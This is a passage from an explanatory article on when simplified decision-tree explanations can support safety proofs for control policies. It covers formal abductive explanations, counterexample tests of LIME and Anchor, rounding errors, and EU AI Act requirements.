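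The shortened policy never lets the tank overflow, and this is easy to prove. But the original lets it overflow after about 1,000 steps on average, even though the two policies agree in 99.9 per cent of the states the original visits. Checking the shortened policy can also find an overflow that never happens in the real tank, if the original opens the valve in time and the shortened policy does not.

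The safe way to avoid both mistakes is to use an *exact explanation*, a description that gives the same action as the running policy in every state it covers. For a safety proof, that description has to cover every reachable state.

### Approximating the physics and approximating the policy

Safety proofs often approximate the motion of the system. This is sound when the proof replaces the true next state with a set that contains it. Suppose the equations of motion include sin θ, for θ between 0 and 0.2095 radians. The proof can replace sin θ with "some number between θ − 0.0016 and θ", because the true value always lies in that range. If it used θ alone, it would describe a slightly different system, and the result might not hold for the real one. A proof can't use an approximate policy for the same reason.

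Bastani and colleagues did the latter in their CartPole proofs, so strictly speaking their results hold for systems that closely resemble CartPole.

Replacing a policy with a simplified tree is an approximation, like replacing sin θ with θ. It substitutes one action for another, so the proof may not cover the action the machine will take.

### Sound uses of a simplified tree

The most direct solution is to let the simplified tree control the system and to verify that tree, as Kinská and colleagues do with their final check. The drawback is any return lost through simplification.

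If the original policy has to stay in control, the designer can prove that it chooses the same action as the simplified tree in every reachable state. The boxes in the safety proof contain every state the simplified tree can reach, so if the two policies agree everywhere inside these boxes, they produce the same runs and the proof covers both. If the original is also a tree, the leaf-by-leaf comparison described earlier is enough, with the limits of each box as extra inequalities. If it is a network, a solver has to do the comparison, which may take as long as verifying the network directly.

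The two policies often disagree somewhere. The designer can then allow both actions wherever the policies might differ, and prove that the system stays safe whichever one the policy takes.

Suppose a heating policy measures the temperature T and the relative humidity h, and heats if T + 0.02h ≤ 21. The humidity is always between 25 and 75 per cent. Replacing h with its midpoint, 50, gives the simplified rule T ≤ 20. Depending on the humidity, the original switches at some temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. For the proof, the heater is therefore

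- on at 19.5 degrees or below
- off above 20.5 degrees
- either on or off in between.

The temperature T rises by 0.5 degrees in each step with the heater on and falls by 0.5 in each step with it off. The room starts between 19 and 21 degrees and must stay in that range. The heater is on only when T is at most 20.5, so the next temperature is at most 21. It is off only when T is above 19.5, so the next temperature is above 19. The room therefore stays within the limits forever under the simplified rule, the original or any mixture of the two. The proof doesn't require a model of how the humidity changes, which might be harder to model than the temperature.

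The result is weaker than a proof for the simplified rule alone. That rule keeps a room that starts between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees within that range, but in very dry air the original rule still heats at 20.5 degrees, and the room reaches 21.

The method fails when two policies are safe separately but not in combination. If the original steers left around an obstacle and the simplified tree steers right, the proof has to cover a car that alternates between the two and drives straight into the obstacle, even though neither policy would do this alone.

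Proofs that a system reaches a goal can fail in a similar way. Suppose a robot moves half a metre per step along a ten-metre corridor with a charger at each end. The original policy goes left from positions up to 6 metres and right beyond that, while the simplified tree switches at 5 metres. Either policy alone always gets the robot to a charger. But if the proof allows either action between 5 and 6 metres, the robot could move back and forth between 5.25 and 5.75 metres forever. The designer then has to shrink the region where both actions are allowed, for example by putting a dropped term back.

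### Rudin's argument against approximate explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining one model with another even when no proof is needed. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. A separate, simpler model must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

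An explanation can also give the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. Similarly, a surrogate for a heating policy may read one of two thermometers in a room while the original reads the other, and their actions will match until one thermometer breaks.

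Rudin advises using a readable model from the start. This seems to lose no accuracy in predicting arrests, where three rules about age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. The evidence is less encouraging in control, where one readable condition is enough for CartPole but none of the readable policies that Kohler and colleagues trained could solve Seaquest.

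One could reply that a separate model doesn't have to be wrong. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) states that for any classifier there is a decision tree with exactly the same decision boundary. This does not hold for finite axis-aligned trees, which cannot match a slanted boundary between continuous variables. Trees with oblique splits can match many neural networks exactly, as Chang and colleagues showed for controllers. But Rudin could answer that such a tree might as well replace the network.

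An exact tree can also be useless as an explanation. An axis-aligned tree needs many tests for a slanted boundary such as y = x. According to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), these tests are about as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

An explanation can be exact without covering every input. For example, "the heater is always on at 19.5 degrees or below" is an exact explanation of part of the heating policy above. It leaves out what happens at higher temperatures and is much simpler than the whole policy.

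### The conditions that guarantee an action

*Formal explanations* are statements of this kind. For a given decision, they name a set of conditions that guarantees the action whatever values the other variables take, and from which no condition can be removed. Researchers call such a set an abductive explanation. In symbols, if the policy takes action a in the state v, a set X of variables is sufficient when

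sᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X implies policy(s) = a,

for every possible state s. In the battery-powered heater, which heats if 10T − B ≤ 150, a temperature of 16 degrees is sufficient on its own, because the heater then comes on at any charge. A full battery is also sufficient on its own. At 18 degrees and 80 per cent charge, the explanation needs both values. A term can thus be irrelevant to one decision and necessary for another.

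In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) apply the idea to whole paths and keep the tests on a path instead of exact values. Their method works on the CartPole tree that Schilling and colleagues verified. That tree pushes left if θ ≤ −0.014. If θ is higher, it pushes left when ω ≤ −0.201 and right otherwise.

The path to the second "push left" contains two tests, θ > −0.014 and ω ≤ −0.201. Only the test on ω is necessary, because the tree would also push left if θ were −0.014 or lower.

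To find such redundant tests, the program tries to drop each variable on the path in turn. It then searches the tree for a leaf with a different action that the remaining tests do not rule out. If there is no such leaf, the variable stays out. The running time is at most proportional to the number of variables times the size of the tree, and is negligible in practice. The resulting explanation cannot be shortened further, but dropping the variables in a different order might have given a shorter one, and finding the shortest possible explanation is NP-hard. In a tree with oblique splits, a linear program for each leaf can check whether the remaining tests rule it out.

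Redundant tests are sometimes unavoidable. Consider a robot that must stop if any of ten sensors detects an obstacle. A tree has to check the sensors one after another, so on one of its paths nine sensors are clear and the tenth detects an obstacle. The tenth reading alone guarantees the stop, which makes the other nine tests redundant. Izza and colleagues prove that every exact tree for a rule of this form has such a path.

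They also found redundancy in most of the trees they examined, including textbook examples. In trees from earlier papers that a program had optimised for accuracy and small size, between 55 and 75 per cent of paths contained redundant tests. One path tested five variables when two were enough. On some larger datasets, a path had more than seven times as many redundant variables as necessary ones. This is also a problem for Rudin's position, because small decision trees are among the models supposed to need no explanation.

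For policies that combine many trees, finding even one formal explanation is NP-hard, though solvers can often find one. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) uses a logic-programming method that can list all the explanations for a decision and account for the user's preferences.

A formal explanation guarantees which action the tree takes, but not what that action leads to. For example, the explanation "The tree pushes left whenever ω ≤ −0.201" is true whether or not pushing left keeps the pole up.

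### Testing popular explanations with a solver

LIME and Anchor are widely used programs that explain single predictions without looking inside the model. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions around one input and reports the most influential variables. Anchor looks for a short rule under which the prediction stays the same when the other variables change.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested whether these explanations guarantee the prediction. They trained ensembles of small decision trees on five datasets and used the solver Z3 to search for counterexamples, inputs that fit the explanation but get a different prediction. The table shows how many explanations had counterexamples and compares the average number of conditions in Anchor's rules with the number in valid explanations from the solver.

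| Dataset | LIME: has a counterexample | Anchor: has a counterexample | Anchor: conditions | Valid explanation: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Bad loans (lending) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Released prisoners (recidivism) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Defendants (compas) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Credit risk (german) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

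Anchor's rules are short mostly because they leave out conditions that matter. In a separate example about animals, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. In the same dataset, a toad has none of these either, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

This test is stricter than the two programs' own aim, since both look only at inputs similar to the one they explain. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the strict test because Anchor's rules are supposed to be sufficient, so the other variables should not matter. But a solver may pick combinations of values that never occur in reality. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) describes an experiment that excluded inputs that contradict known relationships between the variables. This raised the share of correct explanations,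 mostly to over 80 per cent for SHAP, 60 per cent for Anchor and 40 per cent for LIME. The restriction is similar to checking a policy only in its reachable states, and it is only as reliable as the facts used to exclude inputs.

Invalid explanations may still identify the right variables. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) reports that, on two datasets, Anchor and SHAP usually picked variables that are common in exact explanations. But Anchor picked none of them in more than 2,000 cases.

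### Rounding errors in the running program

A tree that is exact on paper can still behave differently in a computer. For example, when x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, the condition x + y ≤ 0.3 is true on paper but false in standard 64-bit arithmetic, where the sum comes out as 0.30000000000000004. With three terms, the order of addition also matters. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives slightly more than 0.6, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives exactly the number the computer stores for 0.6. The condition x + y + z ≤ 0.6 can therefore be true in one program and false in another.

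A test on a single variable avoids this problem because it involves no addition. The threshold still needs the same precision in the proof and in the machine, since 0.1 in 32-bit format is slightly larger than 0.1 in 64-bit format.

König and colleagues found a related effect when they verified CartPole trees before and after pruning. The pruning removes only branches that no state can reach and tests whose leaves share an action, so it does not change the policy. Yet their program proved an average of 63.5 safe steps for the pruned trees and 64.1 for the unpruned ones. They attribute the difference to rounding errors near the splits, which depend on the layout of the tree. Both results are valid because the program rounds every limit outwards.

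For oblique splits, a designer can treat rounding like a dropped term and allow either action close to the boundary. The CartPole rule of Engelhardt and colleagues has four terms, whose absolute values sum to at most 17 within the failure limits and the hand-picked velocity limits used earlier. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and each term goes through at most four operations. The sum is off by at most about 0.000004, which corresponds to a pole angle of 0.0000002 radians. A proof that allows both pushes within this margin of the boundary holds for any order of addition, provided it uses the weights as the machine stores them.

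### What approximate explanations are good for

An engineer can use an approximate tree to find faults by looking for suspicious rules and testing the original policy in those situations. If the original fails even once from a real start state, it is unsafe, however poor the tree's fidelity. A test that finds no failure takes only a little of the engineer's time. The absence of suspicious rules means little, because the approximate tree may have lost the fault, as the shortened policy for the water tank did.

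Approximate information can also help improve a policy. The failed regions that König and colleagues used for retraining may include states that no real run reaches. Even so, after three rounds on CartPole, the trees trained with these regions were proved safe for more steps than the comparison trees in 26 of 48 pairs, and for fewer in 5. Such false alarms could have made the training less efficient but could not have led to a false claim of safety, because every new tree went through its own check.

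Reading a model can be more valuable than a small gain in accuracy. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the available algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Larger improvements came from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Kinská and colleagues regard explaining a controller as an important part of checking the model behind it. If a simplified tree does something odd, there is good reason to re-examine that model, whether or not the tree is exact.

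Operators mainly need to anticipate what a policy will do in ordinary situations. "Go up, then right, then down" is a good description of the robot on the hillside, even if the running policy makes exceptions near obstacles. The danger is that operators rely on the description when an exception occurs. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Telling operators where the summary and the policy may differ would also help.

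### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, heating and electricity. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The Act does not require a mathematical proof or an explanation that matches the system in every case.

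These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, along with the regulations on aviation and machinery, and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026), the requirements will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Machinery no longer falls under the full high-risk rules of the Act. Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, and these should also apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

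For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA separates assurance from explainability, though it recommends considering them together. Explainability means giving users and authorities the information they need to understand what the system is for. Assurance means evidence that the system works safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. It includes verification, robustness tests and configuration control, which records the version in use and the evidence that belongs to it. A proof about a simplified tree applies to that tree, so an applicant who wants to fly the original would have to show why the proof also holds for it.
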